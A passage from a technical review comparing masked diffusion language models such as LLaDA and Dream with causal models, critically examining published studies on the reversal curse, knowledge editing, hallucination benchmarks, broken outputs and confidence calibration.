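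Llama even did better than LLaDA on the backward Wikipedia questions (93% against 78%), possibly because masked fine-tuning puts the clue before the answer, as a question does. Llama therefore would not need the transfer between forward and reverse prompts that LLaDA relies on. Llama's much longer pretraining could also have helped.

### Questions in a new form

He and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about LLaDA. They used facts about real parents and children from *PORE*, a method and dataset introduced in *Rethinking the Reversal Curse of LLMs* (Lu and colleagues, 2024). They first trained the base version of LLaDA for three passes over 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", with random tokens hidden. They then trained it for 50 passes over questions and answers about the same facts, all in one form, such as "A's parent is whom?", with only the answer hidden.

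The test used four forms of question and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the right name exactly. A second experiment did the same with 1,697 companies and their chief executives.

| Change from the trained form | Parent–child question | Accuracy | Company–CEO question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Who is A's parent? | 92.0% | Who is A's CEO? | 83.7% |
| New wording | Whose child is A? | 24.5% | Whose company is A? | 77.8% |
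| Reversed | Whose parent is B? | 24.9% | What is B CEO of? | 0.4% |
| Reversed, with a new relation word | Who is B's child? | 46.7% | What is B's company? | 0.3% |

For questions about parents and children, rewording lowered accuracy as much as reversal did. "Whose child is A?" has the same clue and answer as the trained question, but accuracy fell by 67.5 percentage points. "Who is B's child?" reverses the direction and replaces "parent" with "child", yet LLaDA did better on it than on either question with only one of those changes.

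The form of the sentence may explain this odd ranking. "Who is A's parent?" and "Who is B's child?" both ask for somebody's relative, and training on either one gave 47% or 48% on the other. Training on one of the two "whose" questions gave only about 13% or 14% on the other.

For companies, rewording lowered the score by only 6 points, while reversal lowered it to almost zero. Rewording probably had little effect because the model could rely on the company's name. If the only facts in training are about companies and their CEOs, that name is enough to show that the answer is a person. In the other dataset, the answer to a question about a person could be a parent or a child, so the model has to use the relation word.

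Dream-7B also did poorly on reversed parent–child questions, answering 21.3% correctly compared with 78.1% in the trained direction. LLaDA's best reversed score, 46.7%, is close to the 50% that Ma and colleagues reported for a causal model with their identity statements. The two tests used different facts, but neither result fits the idea that masked models can reverse facts and causal models cannot.

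*Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (2024) reports an earlier experiment with causal models on parent–child facts, which found the opposite sensitivity. Accuracy depended heavily on whether the parent's or the child's name came first, while the choice between "parent" and "child" made almost no difference. Such facts therefore don't always lead to the trouble with rewording that LLaDA had. That trouble could still come from the unusual training, with 50 passes over a single form of question.

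Fine-tuning on another dataset also made LLaDA dependent on the exact wording of the prompt. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, taught it 500 altered facts while limiting how much its weights could change. LLaDA then gave the new answer to 99% of the trained prompts but only 28% of paraphrases. They note that causal models show the same weakness after this kind of fine-tuning.

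BERT-type models showed such inconsistency well before LLaDA existed. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar and colleagues (2021) gave these models several wordings of the same fill-in-the-blank question and found that the answers often changed. Seeing the text on both sides of a blank therefore did not make the older models consistent either.

As with GPT-4's answers about the US anthem, such inconsistency makes it unclear what the model holds to be true.

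### Three suspected causes

He and colleagues suggest three causes and combine a remedy for each in their method, DiffER.

| Suspected cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Masking splits names, so the model learns their parts separately | Hide every token of a name whenever any of them is hidden |
| The training text states each fact in one direction only | Add both directions for 200 facts |
| The model does not learn how "parent" and "child" are related | For 200 facts, train it to complete "A's parent is B. Therefore, A is B's \_\_\_" |

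The evidence for these causes comes mainly from sorting LLaDA's wrong answers. An answer that contains part of the right name, such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" for Charles Schermerhorn, counts towards the first cause. An answer that repeats the name in the question, such as "Manny De La Garza" for Manny De La Garza's child, counts towards the second, and all other wrong answers count towards the third. Sorting the errors this way doesn't establish what produced them.

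One example suggests a simpler cause. When asked for Johnny Depp's child, LLaDA answered "Betty Sue Palmer", who was Depp's mother, although He and colleagues describe her as unrelated. The model had apparently answered the question about parents, which it had been trained on for 50 passes, instead of the one about children.

With all three remedies, LLaDA's accuracy rose by 5.8 points on the trained question, 3.6 on the reworded one, and 1.4 and 3.1 on the two reversed ones. For companies, the reversed scores rose from below 1% to just under 3%. LLaDA still got most reversed questions wrong, though He et al. call the reduction in the reversal curse significant.

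Even these small gains need not mean that LLaDA learned to reverse facts in general. The 200 facts with both directions came from the same set of 1,513. If the test included them, memorising their reversed answers would already have raised a score of 24.9% by

$$\frac{200}{1513}\times(100-24.9)\approx 9.9$$

percentage points. The actual gain on that question was 1.4. Separate tests of the remedies also give little support to the claim that reversed data is the main driver. On "Who is B's child?", adding both directions gained 1.1 points, less than the 2.1 from hiding whole names and the 2.4 from the exercise on relation words.

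### Names of several tokens

Long names do cause trouble for masked models in some settings. Park and Jo studied knowledge editing, which changes a stored fact by calculating an adjustment to a few of the network's weights. They chose new answers of one to four tokens and checked how often each model produced them after the edit.

| Tokens in the new answer | Llama | LLaDA | Qwen | Dream | LLaDA, corrected edit |
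|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 92% | 100% | 97% | (not needed) |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 99% | 88% | 87% |
| 3 | 92% | 33% | 97% | 47% | 76% |
| 4 | 89% | 27% | 95% | 34% | 73% |

The standard edit raises the probability of the new answer when all its tokens are blank, but it may no longer work once LLaDA has filled in some of them. Park and Jo tested four-token answers for which every correct token was the top prediction at first. After they filled in the first token correctly, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong in 53% of cases. The corrected edit also accounts for partly filled answers.

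This finding is in tension with DiffER's first remedy, which hides whole names and so removes partly filled names from the first stage of training. Park and Jo improved results by including them. The comparison does not refute the remedy, because the settings differ and ordinary masked training covers partly filled answers anyway. But it suggests that a broken name can come from a state that training covered too little, even if the model has not stored the parts of the name separately.

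### Why wording affects the lookup

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, looked for the point at which LLaDA retrieves a fact. They hid both the subject of a fact and its answer, so the model could no longer predict the answer. They then restored selected internal values from a run with the subject visible and measured how much of the answer's lost probability came back.

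| Values restored at the subject's position | Recovery of the answer's probability |
|---|---|
| Attention in the first layer | 24% |
| Feed-forward parts of the next eight layers | 78% |
| Both | 94% |

When the subject's tokens could attend only to the words that express the relation, 84% of the first layer's effect remained. The first layer therefore seems to combine the subject with the relation's wording at the subject's position, and the next layers use the result to look up the fact. In a causal model, the subject's position cannot receive information from later words, so the lookup there depends mainly on the subject's name. When the answer was visible and the subject hidden, LLaDA performed the same lookup from the answer's position.

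Under this account, "A's parent" and "whose child is A" start the lookup from different internal states, even though both contain A and need the same answer. Training that changes what LLaDA retrieves from one state may barely change what it retrieves from the other. Guo and colleagues' edits show what this would look like, though they did not repeat the DiffER experiment. The next table gives accuracy on reversed questions about the edited facts.

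| Change to the model | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 19.9% | 18.4% |
| Edit in the forward direction | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Edit in both directions | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Edit in both directions, with parts of the wording masked | 63.2% | 83.6% |

The forward edit did not help the models answer reversed questions, although both models can attend in both directions. This fits the theory of shared evidence, because the name that answers the reversed question was never a target of that edit. Masking parts of the relation's wording during the edit made it work for more forms of the question. On LLaDA, masking also raised accuracy on paraphrased forward questions from 65.5% to 84.6%.

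### Why the two studies disagree

Scoring explains some of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues' measure gives half the points to the answer "Charles Bhermerhorn" and full points to a full sentence that contains the right name, while He and colleagues' measure gives no points to either. But the difference between 0.3% on reversed company questions and 78% on backward Wikipedia questions is far too large for lenient marking alone to explain, and Llama scored zero on name-first facts under the same lenient marking.

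The amount and type of training probably matter more. Pan and colleagues trained on the statements themselves throughout, and LLaDA's best result on the 60 sentences came after 1,920 steps. With 64 texts per step, that is about 2,000 passes. In He and colleagues' experiment, LLaDA made three passes over the statements. If both names in "A's parent is B" have two tokens, the chance that a pass hides all of A and leaves all of B visible is

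$$\int_0^1 t^2(1-t)^2\,dt=\frac{1}{30}.$$

This treatment is the most relevant to the reversed question, but only about one fact in ten receives it even once in three passes. Draws that hide part of a name can also teach the model something.

The next 50 passes could not make up for this, because A was always visible and never a target. The same was true of the runs by Coda-Forno et al. that ended with no backward accuracy. These passes may also have weakened what the model learned in the first stage. He et al. give no scores from before the training, so it is unclear how many of these real families and companies LLaDA already knew.

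The questions also differ in wording. Pan and colleagues told the program that wrote the Wikipedia questions to use the article's exact words as clues, and their backward questions about fictitious people repeat the description almost word for word, so both sets test reversal with familiar wording. Two of He and colleagues' four parent–child questions replace "parent" with "child", so answering them also requires knowing that one relation is the inverse of the other. By Jeon and colleagues' definition, a valid reversed question must express the inverse relation and not merely swap the names.

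The studies are therefore compatible. LLaDA can retrieve new facts in both directions from a familiar clue if it trains on the statements for a long time and every name is often a target. It cannot do this after short training followed by practice on one form of question, and it is then sensitive to wording. Testing a model with He and colleagues' four questions after Pan and colleagues' longer training, and scoring by exact match, would show how much of the failure comes from the training and how much from the relation words.

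## False statements and invented entities in two matched pairs of models

Tests of newly taught facts count right answers, but honesty also depends on whether a model that lacks the answer admits ignorance or states something false. Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, compared these outcomes in two pairs of base models, LLaDA-8B with Llama 3 8B and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, without teaching them anything first. In both pairs, the masked model gave fewer correct answers, a larger share of its claims were unsupported, and it accepted more invented names as real. Guo and Tan attribute the difference mainly to the diffusion process, but their evidence for this cause is much weaker than their evidence that the difference exists.

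### Three tests

The tests come from the *HalluLens* benchmark (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025). *HalluLens* defines a hallucination by comparing the answer with the model's training data or prompt, not with the world. If a model's training data end in 2023 and it names the Tokyo Games as the latest Summer Olympics, it is out of date but not hallucinating. Few developers publish their training data, so the benchmark draws its questions from Wikipedia, which most developers presumably train on.

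The first test has 5,000 short questions, such as "Who played flute on 'Living in the Material World'?" They cover ten levels of difficulty, from obscure pages to prominent ones. Another language model sorts each answer into correct, incorrect or refused, where a refusal means declining to answer for lack of knowledge. The hallucination rate counts only the questions that the model attempted. If $r$ is the share of questions refused and $h$ the hallucination rate, the shares of all questions with a correct and a false answer are

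$$\text{correct}=(1-r)(1-h),\qquad \text{false}=(1-r)\,h.$$

Qwen, for example, had a refusal rate of 18.12% and a hallucination rate of 89.06%. It refused 906 of the 5,000 questions and attempted 4,094. It got about 3,646 of those wrong and about 448 right, so it answered 9.0% of all the questions correctly. Guo and Tan report 9.06%. The mismatch is larger for Dream (6.04% reported, 5.45% by the formula), perhaps because the judge marked some answers as both refused and correct.

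A model can lower its hallucination rate by refusing more often, so the rate means little on its own. In Bang and colleagues' results, the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 83% of the questions and got 48% of the rest wrong. Mistral 7B refused 8% and got 81% of the rest wrong, but it answered 17.3% of all the questions correctly, compared with 8.7% for Llama.

The second test requires at least a paragraph on each of 250 topics. A language model splits each answer into separate claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. Precision is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, up to a maximum of 1, so a very short answer cannot score well. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. An answer with 20 claims, 8 of them supported, has a precision of 40%, a recall of 25% and an F1 of 31%. Some unsupported claims may be true, because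 the check uses only a few Wikipedia passages.

For the third test, Guo and Tan made 2,000 names, such as "Amlojack organogel", by recombining parts of the names of real species and medicines. They then asked the models to describe the things named. A model fails if it treats the thing as real.

Guo and Tan used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the questions and judge the answers. The masked models started with 256 blanks for the short tests and 1,024 for the long one. They fixed one token per step and did not divide the answer into blocks. LLaDA used the confidence rule, and Dream used the entropy rule.

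### More errors from the masked models

| Measure | Llama | LLaDA | Qwen | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions refused | 28.7% | 21.4% | 18.1% | 27.0% |
| Short questions answered correctly | 10.3% | 3.9% | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| Hallucination rate | 85.9% | 95.1% | 89.1% | 92.5% |
| Long answers, precision | 40.8% | 27.1% | 37.6% | 34.5% |
| Long answers, recall | 29.3% | 30.6% | 44.1% | 40.0% |
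| Long answers, F1 | 30.6% | 27.2% | 38.7% | 34.0% |
| Invented entities accepted | 73.4% | 87.1% | 94.1% | 98.5% |

With 5,000 questions, chance alone would rarely produce a three-point gap in correct answers. By the formula, the masked model LLaDA gave false answers to a larger share of all short questions than Llama did (75% against 61%), but the other masked model, Dream, gave false answers to a smaller share than Qwen did (68% against 73%) because it refused more often. Dream also gave fewer correct answers than Qwen.

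In the long answers, LLaDA's recall is slightly higher than Llama's, at 9.8 supported claims per answer compared with 9.4. Dividing these by precision suggests that LLaDA made about 36 claims per answer and Llama about 23. This is a rough estimate because it treats averages as if they came from a single answer. By this estimate, LLaDA made nearly twice as many unsupported claims as Llama.

Guo and Tan also had three people label a sample of the outputs. The automatic judge agreed with them on 88% of short answers, 84% of claims and 91% of the answers about invented entities. The 12% disagreement on short answers is large compared with the gaps of three to six points in correct answers. The comparison still holds if the judge makes the same mistakes for both models in a pair, but Guo and Tan don't report agreement separately for each model. Masked models sometimes produce garbled text, which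 may be harder to classify.

### Knowledge as an alternative explanation

All four models did badly. Even Llama, the most accurate, was wrong in 86% of its attempts. The two causal models differed by 21 points on invented entities, more than the gap within either pair (14 and 4 points). Base models are not specially trained to answer questions or decline to, so a high acceptance rate is unsurprising whatever their training objective.

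Guo and Tan consider LLaDA and Llama comparable because they have similar architectures, sizes and scores on general benchmarks. Nie and colleagues found that the two score almost the same on MMLU (65.9% and 65.4%). But MMLU is a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, whereas half of the short questions come from the less prominent Wikipedia pages and offer no choices. A model with a sixth of Llama's training data could match it on common knowledge even if that data contained far fewer obscure facts, or repeated them too rarely for the model to learn them.

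LLaDA showed a similar lack of knowledge in a test on Chinese poetry. Nie and colleagues used 496 pairs of lines from famous poems, giving chat models one line and asking for the next or previous one.

| Chat model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA gave the correct next line far less often than Qwen, but its accuracy fell much less when the task was to give the previous line. Guo and Tan write that the reversal curse "is not fully mitigated" in masked models, but none of their three tests covers the same fact in both directions. Their results therefore don't show whether the curse contributed to any of the errors.

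Dream began with Qwen's weights, so Guo and Tan attribute differences between the two mainly to how they generate text. However, they acknowledge that converting Qwen into a masked model changed its stored knowledge. Dream may have lost some of Qwen's rarer facts when Ye and colleagues trained it further on general text, mathematics and code. Its MMLU score is slightly lower (69.5% against 71.9%). A fair control would be a copy of Qwen given the same further training but with the causal objective. If that copy also dropped from 9% to 6% on the short questions, the further training could explain Dream's result without masked training or decoding order.

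Guo and Tan suggest that the problem is partly that masked models can't correct a token once they have chosen it, so early errors affect everything that follows. That may cause some errors, but causal models can't correct their tokens either, so it doesn't explain on its own why masked models do worse.

On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Nie and colleagues instead report a slightly higher score for the base version of LLaDA (46.4%) than for Llama (44.0%). LLaDA's score is the best from five settings of an adjustment that strengthens the prompt's influence, which could account for the 2.4-point lead. The score also comes from comparing the probabilities of given answers, so LLaDA did not have to write anything. Ye and colleagues give no TruthfulQA score for Dream. Bang and colleagues argue that the test measures factual accuracy more than hallucination, because a model that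 repeats a popular misconception is often repeating its training data. They also found wrong reference answers in the test.

### Chat versions and admitting ignorance

Most people use chat versions, which developers can train to decline questions. Guo and Tan also tested these versions and added two masked models that write in blocks. Fast-dLLM v2 began as the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. LLaDA2.0-mini, which has 16 billion parameters, began as the causal model Ling-mini-2.0.

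| Chat model | Type | Short questions refused | Short questions correct | Precision of long answers | Median claims per long answer | Invented entities accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | causal | 10.9% | 16.8% | 36.8% | 48 | 96.3% |
| LLaDA-8B | masked | 11.6% | 4.7% | 35.2% | 10 | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | causal | 18.8% | 10.6% | 39.1% | 54 | 79.6% |
| Dream-7B | masked | 11.3% | 6.8% | 95.0% | 2 | 48.0% |
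| Fast-dLLM v2 | masked, in blocks | 2.3% | 8.6% | 37.2% | 43 | 78.6% |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | causal | 4.8% | 9.0% | 32.9% | 72 | 80.2% |
| LLaDA2.0-mini | masked, in blocks | 5.9% | 9.5% | 33.5% | 43 | 39.3% |

On short questions, LLaDA and Dream are again less accurate than their causal partners. LLaDA2.0-mini scores half a point higher than its causal partner, Ling, a difference within sampling error. Masked training in blocks therefore does not necessarily reduce factual accuracy when it starts from a trained causal model.

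Dream's 95% precision is an artefact of how few claims the model made. It refused or returned nothing for almost every request for a long answer, and Guo and Tan extracted only 23 claims from all its answers, compared with 13,281 from Qwen's. When asked about invented entities, Dream often replied that it couldn't provide information on medications, which is a safety rule rather than an admission of ignorance. Bang and colleagues found that Google's Gemma models also refuse to discuss any medicine, real or not. The test has no real medicines for comparison, so it can't distinguish recognising a fake name from avoiding the whole subject.

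Guo and Tan attribute Dream's very short answers to immature fine-tuning, but the decoding may also have contributed. Their setup does not generate text in blocks, which the chat version of LLaDA needs to keep end-of-text markers from filling its answers. In Nie and colleagues' tests, that version solved 12.9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K without blocks and 73.8% with them. If Guo and Tan used the same setup for the chat versions, as their description implies, end-of-text markers could explain why LLaDA and Dream wrote so little. The two models built to write in blocks produced far longer answers.

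LLaDA2.0-mini has the best score on invented entities, and its refusals look more selective than Dream's. It refused 61% of the questions about invented things but only 6% of the short questions, which do have answers. Many of its refusals were formulaic. Of 1,215 refusals, 564 contained "As of now, there is no..." and 297 began by suggesting a misunderstanding. Guo and Tan leave open whether the model judges its own uncertainty well or learned a bias towards refusing. The results on the short questions suggest that any such ability is mostly limited to unfamiliar names, because the model was wrong in 90% of its attempts and still seldom declined to answer.

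Conversion to a masked model can reduce refusals, as it did for Fast-dLLM v2. *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (Hou and Kwok, 2026) reports that the conversion took only 1 billion tokens of further training. Afterwards, the model accepted invented entities about as often as Qwen but refused 2% of the short questions instead of 19%. The share of questions it answered falsely rose from 71% to 89%. The conversion examples may have contained few refusals, in which case further training of a causal model on the same examples could have had a similar effect.

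Causal models differ just as much from one another. The chat version of Llama 3 8B accepted 96% of the invented names in Guo and Tan's test, while the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B accepted 20% of the same type of names in Bang and colleagues' test. The two tests used different names and judges, but those differences can hardly explain most of a 76-point gap between two causal models of the same size from the same company. How often a chat model admits ignorance therefore seems to depend much more on its fine-tuning than on the order in which it predicts tokens.

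### More denoising steps

Guo and Tan repeated the test of long answers with the base models, filling 1,024 blanks in 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 steps, or eight, four, two or one token per step. LLaDA's F1 stayed at about 27%. Dream's rose with each increase in steps but reached only 34.0%, below Qwen's 38.7%.

They attribute this to decoding order. They say LLaDA writes almost from left to right, so extra steps change little, while Dream fills in text out of order and makes better use of context on both sides. In their example, both models answer a question about the Teton Range. After 16 steps, LLaDA had written the beginning of a sentence, while Dream had also filled in the word "Park" further along, with blanks in between.

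Measurements over many answers contradict this picture. In *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) recorded how often each model filled the leftmost remaining blank when solving mathematics problems. LLaDA did so in 73% of cases and Dream in 92%. LLaDA wrote in blocks, which makes its order more left-to-right, so the difference would probably be larger without them. Dream's stricter order is consistent with its origin as a causal model. On programming problems, Hou and Kwok found that SDAR, another masked model that began as a causal one, also kept closer to left-to-right order than LLaDA, though SDAR's training in blocks may have contributed. However, Li and colleagues used the confidence rule for both models, and mathematics and code may encourage a stricter order than an encyclopaedic answer does. A direct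 test would be to measure the order in Guo and Tan's own answers and swap the two models' decoding rules.

Guo and Tan also say that Dream's "adaptive noise rescheduling" lets the model fix a variable number of tokens per step, but Ye and colleagues describe the mechanism as changing only how much each blank counts in the training loss.

Guo and Tan call Dream's improvement "refinement", which is also misleading because neither model revises a token it has fixed. Dream's curve may instead rise because the damage from fixing eight tokens at once fades as that number falls to one.

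LLaDA should have this problem too, so its flat curve is more surprising. Nie and colleagues found that its base version solved mathematics and programming problems more accurately with more steps, up to one token per step. *Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that LLaDA decodes well at one or two tokens per step but much worse at more than two. The curve may be flat because LLaDA's errors in the long answers come mostly from facts it never learned. Extra steps can't supply those facts, although they can make words fit together better.

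### Broken answers

Some of the masked models' errors were broken text instead of plausible falsehoods. Guo and Tan sorted them into three types:

- Premature termination: the answer stops abruptly. For one invented medicine, the whole answer was "Sure, I can help you with that."
- Incomplete denoising: the answer contains gaps, repeated fragments or empty filler. One answer says that a class of submarine "had a crew of" and gives no number, and another consists of the letters "erserserse" over and over.
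- Context intrusion: the answer switches to an unrelated subject, often mathematics or code. Asked who wrote the dialogue *Hortensius*, a model named the playwright Terence (the author was Cicero) and then began adding huge numbers.

They had people label 200 such outputs, and some outputs showed more than one type.

| Model | Premature termination | Incomplete denoising | Context intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
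| LLaDA | 18% | 60% | 38% |
| Dream | 13% | 44% | 58% |

These figures are shares of broken outputs, not of all false answers. Guo and Tan don't report how many false answers were broken, so the figures can't be used to work out how much of the gap between masked and causal models comes from broken text. A string of repeated letters is unlikely to deceive anyone, but if the judge counts it as an incorrect answer, it raises the hallucination rate as much as a convincing false date does.

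Guo and Tan attribute all three types to tokens that the model fixes too early. The beginning and end of an answer may form separately and not fit together, so the model cuts the text short. A meaningless token near the end may distort everything before it. A number or a programming keyword that appears by chance in a later position may pull the text towards mathematics or code. These explanations are plausible, but Guo and Tan did not test them. They could have done so by replacing the suspicious token and decoding the rest again, for example.

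Context intrusion may have a simpler cause. The model must fill all 256 blanks even if the answer needs only ten, and LLaDA's developers did not train its base version to pad short texts with end markers. The model therefore has to put something in the space after the answer. Dream's further training included a lot of mathematics and code, which may be why these subjects turn up. A causal base model can also produce unrelated text after answering if nothing stops it. Guo and Tan call these failures unique to diffusion, but they did not label the causal models' outputs in the same way.

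### Invented objects in pictures

The closest newer test, *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026), had models describe 500 photographs and counted the objects they mentioned that were not in the picture. This measures agreement with the input rather than knowledge from training, so it does not replicate Guo and Tan's tests.

| Model | Type | Mentioned objects not in the picture |
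|---|---|---|
| Dream-VL | diffusion | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | causal | 14.0% |
| LaViDa-Dream | diffusion | 15.1% |
| LLaDA-V | diffusion | 15.6% |
| Dimple | diffusion | 19.6% |

Dream-VL had the lowest rate of invented objects of all the models tested, including the causal ones, so diffusion models don't necessarily invent more objects than causal ones. Dimple did substantially worse than LLaVA-Next, a causal model trained on the same data. When Dimple wrote left to right, its rate of invented objects fell from 19.6% to 16.2%, and the share of its descriptions with language errors fell from 13.8% to 2.0%. Its weights were the same in both runs, so the way it decoded the text caused some of the invented objects and most of the language errors.

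## LLaDA's confidence on mathematics and on trivia

A model that often states falsehoods is less dangerous if its confidence drops when it is wrong. *The Confidence Paradox* (Li, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether LLaDA's confidence drops in this way and compared it with the confidence of two causal models. On some sets of mathematics problems, LLaDA's confidence was far too high but separated right answers from wrong ones better than the causal models' confidence did. On trivia questions, LLaDA's confidence was even higher and hardly separated right answers from wrong ones.

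### Rating a finished answer

The three models were the chat versions of LLaDA-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Four of the five tests were sets of mathematics problems: GSM8K (1,319 school word problems), SVAMP (shorter problems), GSM-Hard (more difficult problems) and MATH-500 (500 competition problems). The models wrote out their reasoning for these problems in up to 512 tokens (256 for SVAMP), and a program compared the final number with the correct one. The fifth test was TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the models answered directly in at most 64 tokens.

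The confidence in an answer is the average probability of its $m$ tokens, including any reasoning. What differs between the two kinds of model is the probability that goes into the average:

$$c=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i,\qquad p_i^{\text{causal}}=p(x_i\mid q,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),\qquad p_i^{\text{LLaDA}}=p(x_i\mid q,x_1,\dots,x_m).$$

Here $q$ is the question. A causal model gives each token a probability before writing it, and Li and colleagues record these values. For LLaDA, they run the network once more over the completed answer and record the probability of each token at its own position. This extra pass has no blanks, so the input already contains the token $x_i$ when LLaDA computes its probability.

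The probability of a token given a text that contains it is always 1. LLaDA's score falls below 1 only because the network does not copy its input perfectly. It is not trained to do so, since the masked loss counts only blanks and is therefore zero on a finished text, as Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) also explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*. LLaDA's score is a by-product of training to fill blanks, whereas a causal model's score is exactly what its training optimises.

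Li and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores are not strictly equivalent as probabilities. Hiding each token in turn and predicting it from all the others would give a score closer to LLaDA's training, but this takes one pass per token, or up to 512 for a single answer. They do not report trying it.

### Good ranking on two of five tests

| Test | LLaDA, ECE | Qwen, ECE | Llama, ECE | LLaDA, AUROC | Qwen, AUROC | Llama, AUROC |
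|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2% | 11.7% | 9.0% | 0.826 | 0.611 | 0.737 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 49.6% | 33.9% | 0.836 | 0.549 | 0.576 |
| GSM-Hard | 68.2% | 41.9% | 57.8% | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.691 |
| SVAMP | 10.8% | 10.2% | 7.1% | 0.680 | 0.560 | 0.790 |
| TriviaQA | 56.0% | 30.3% | 13.1% | 0.533 | 0.850 | 0.839 |

LLaDA has the highest ECE on every test. Its AUROC is clearly the best on GSM8K and MATH-500, about equal to the others on GSM-Hard, and lower than Llama's on SVAMP. On TriviaQA, LLaDA's AUROC is close to 0.5, the value for a random ranking, while both causal models have a higher AUROC than they do on any of the mathematics tests.

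Li and colleagues emphasise the comparison with Qwen on GSM8K, where LLaDA leads by 0.215. Resampling the problems gave a 95% interval of 0.170 to 0.259, so the lead does not depend on a few favourable problems. But LLaDA leads Llama by only 0.089 on the same problems, less than the 0.126 gap between the two causal models. Both causal chat models were also trained with reinforcement learning, which can distort token probabilities, and LLaDA was not.

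LLaDA's confidence averaged 9.7 percentage points higher on correct GSM8K answers than on wrong ones, compared with 1.3 points for Qwen. Its overall average was about 94%, which puts the correct answers near 98% and the wrong ones near 88%. The difference helps rank answers, but anyone who took the 88% at face value would trust most of LLaDA's wrong answers.

LLaDA's better ranking also did not give users fewer errors. When only the most confident answers were kept, the error rate averaged over all possible cut-offs was 17.6% for LLaDA and 14.4% for Qwen, which had fewer wrong answers to begin with. Qwen's ranking improved greatly when it answered each question five times and its confidence was measured by the share of answers that agreed. Its AUROC rose to 0.863 and the majority answer was right 89.4% of the time, but this took about six times as long as a single answer.

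### Overconfidence or lower accuracy?

A higher ECE does not have to mean higher confidence. If a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy in every group of answers, all the gaps have the same sign and the formula for ECE reduces to

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\text{mean confidence}-\text{accuracy}.$$

If some groups are underconfident, the ECE is larger than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so accuracy plus ECE is an upper limit on mean confidence. On GSM8K, Li and colleagues found that each model's ECE, LLaDA's and Qwen's, stayed the same however they grouped the answers (10, 15 or 30 groups of equal width, or 15 of equal size). We would expect this if the models were overconfident in every group, in which case accuracy plus ECE equals mean confidence.

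| Test | LLaDA, accuracy | LLaDA, confidence | Qwen, accuracy | Qwen, confidence | Llama, accuracy | Llama, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.9% | 94.1% | 79.8% | 91.5% | 82.2% | 91.2% |
| MATH-500 | 15.6% | 89.1% | 46.8% | 96.4% | 56.8% | 90.7% |
| GSM-Hard | 24.8% | 93.0% | 52.4% | 94.3% | 32.1% | 89.9% |
| SVAMP | 86.2% | 97.0% | 83.1% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 91.4% |
| TriviaQA | 43.4% | 99.4% | 57.8% | 88.1% | 73.5% | 86.6% |

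On GSM8K, LLaDA's ECE is 19.5 points higher than Qwen's. Of that gap, 16.9 points come from its lower accuracy and 2.6 from its higher confidence. On MATH-500, LLaDA is less confident than Qwen, and its higher ECE comes entirely from its lower accuracy.

Qwen's own results also show that little of the difference in calibration remains once accuracy is equal. On the third of GSM8K problems for which it wrote the longest solutions, Qwen was right 62.9% of the time, the same as LLaDA on the whole set. Its ECE on those problems was 28.4%, close to LLaDA's 31.2%.

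Some of LLaDA's errors may come from decoding too many tokens at once. Li and colleagues used 128 denoising steps for up to 512 tokens, an average of four tokens per step, and LLaDA performs much worse when it decodes more than two per step. Nie and colleagues measured 73.8% accuracy for the same chat model on GSM8K. With that accuracy and unchanged confidence, the ECE would be about 20%.

On TriviaQA, by contrast, LLaDA's ECE is 25.7 points above Qwen's, and 11.3 of those points come from higher confidence. LLaDA was wrong on more than half of the questions, but its confidence averaged about 99%. The causal models were also overconfident, at 87% to 88%, but their confidence differed more between correct and incorrect answers.

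Li and colleagues also found that LLaDA's calibration worsens as problems get harder. They measured difficulty by counting the arithmetic operations in each GSM8K reference solution. From the easiest group (up to 4 operations) to the hardest (11 or more), accuracy fell from 72.4% to 52.0% and ECE rose from 21.8% to 41.7%. ECE rose because LLaDA's implied mean confidence barely changed (94.2% to 93.7%) as its accuracy fell.

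*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial language models are also more overconfident on hard tasks, so the pattern is not limited to masked models. From Qwen's shortest GSM8K solutions to its longest, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 62.9%, but implied confidence stayed at 91% to 92%.

Within each level of difficulty, LLaDA's confidence still correlated with being right, with a correlation of 0.50 for the easiest group and 0.34 for the hardest. Telling easy problems from hard ones therefore only partly explains why its confidence ranks answers well on GSM8K.

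### Recalibration with one temperature or five

Li and colleagues fitted a temperature on 30% of the problems in each test and measured the effect on the other 70%. They applied it to each answer's single confidence value, which doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence.

| Model and test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 31.0% | 12.1% | 0.826 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 11.7% | 2.3% | 0.622 |
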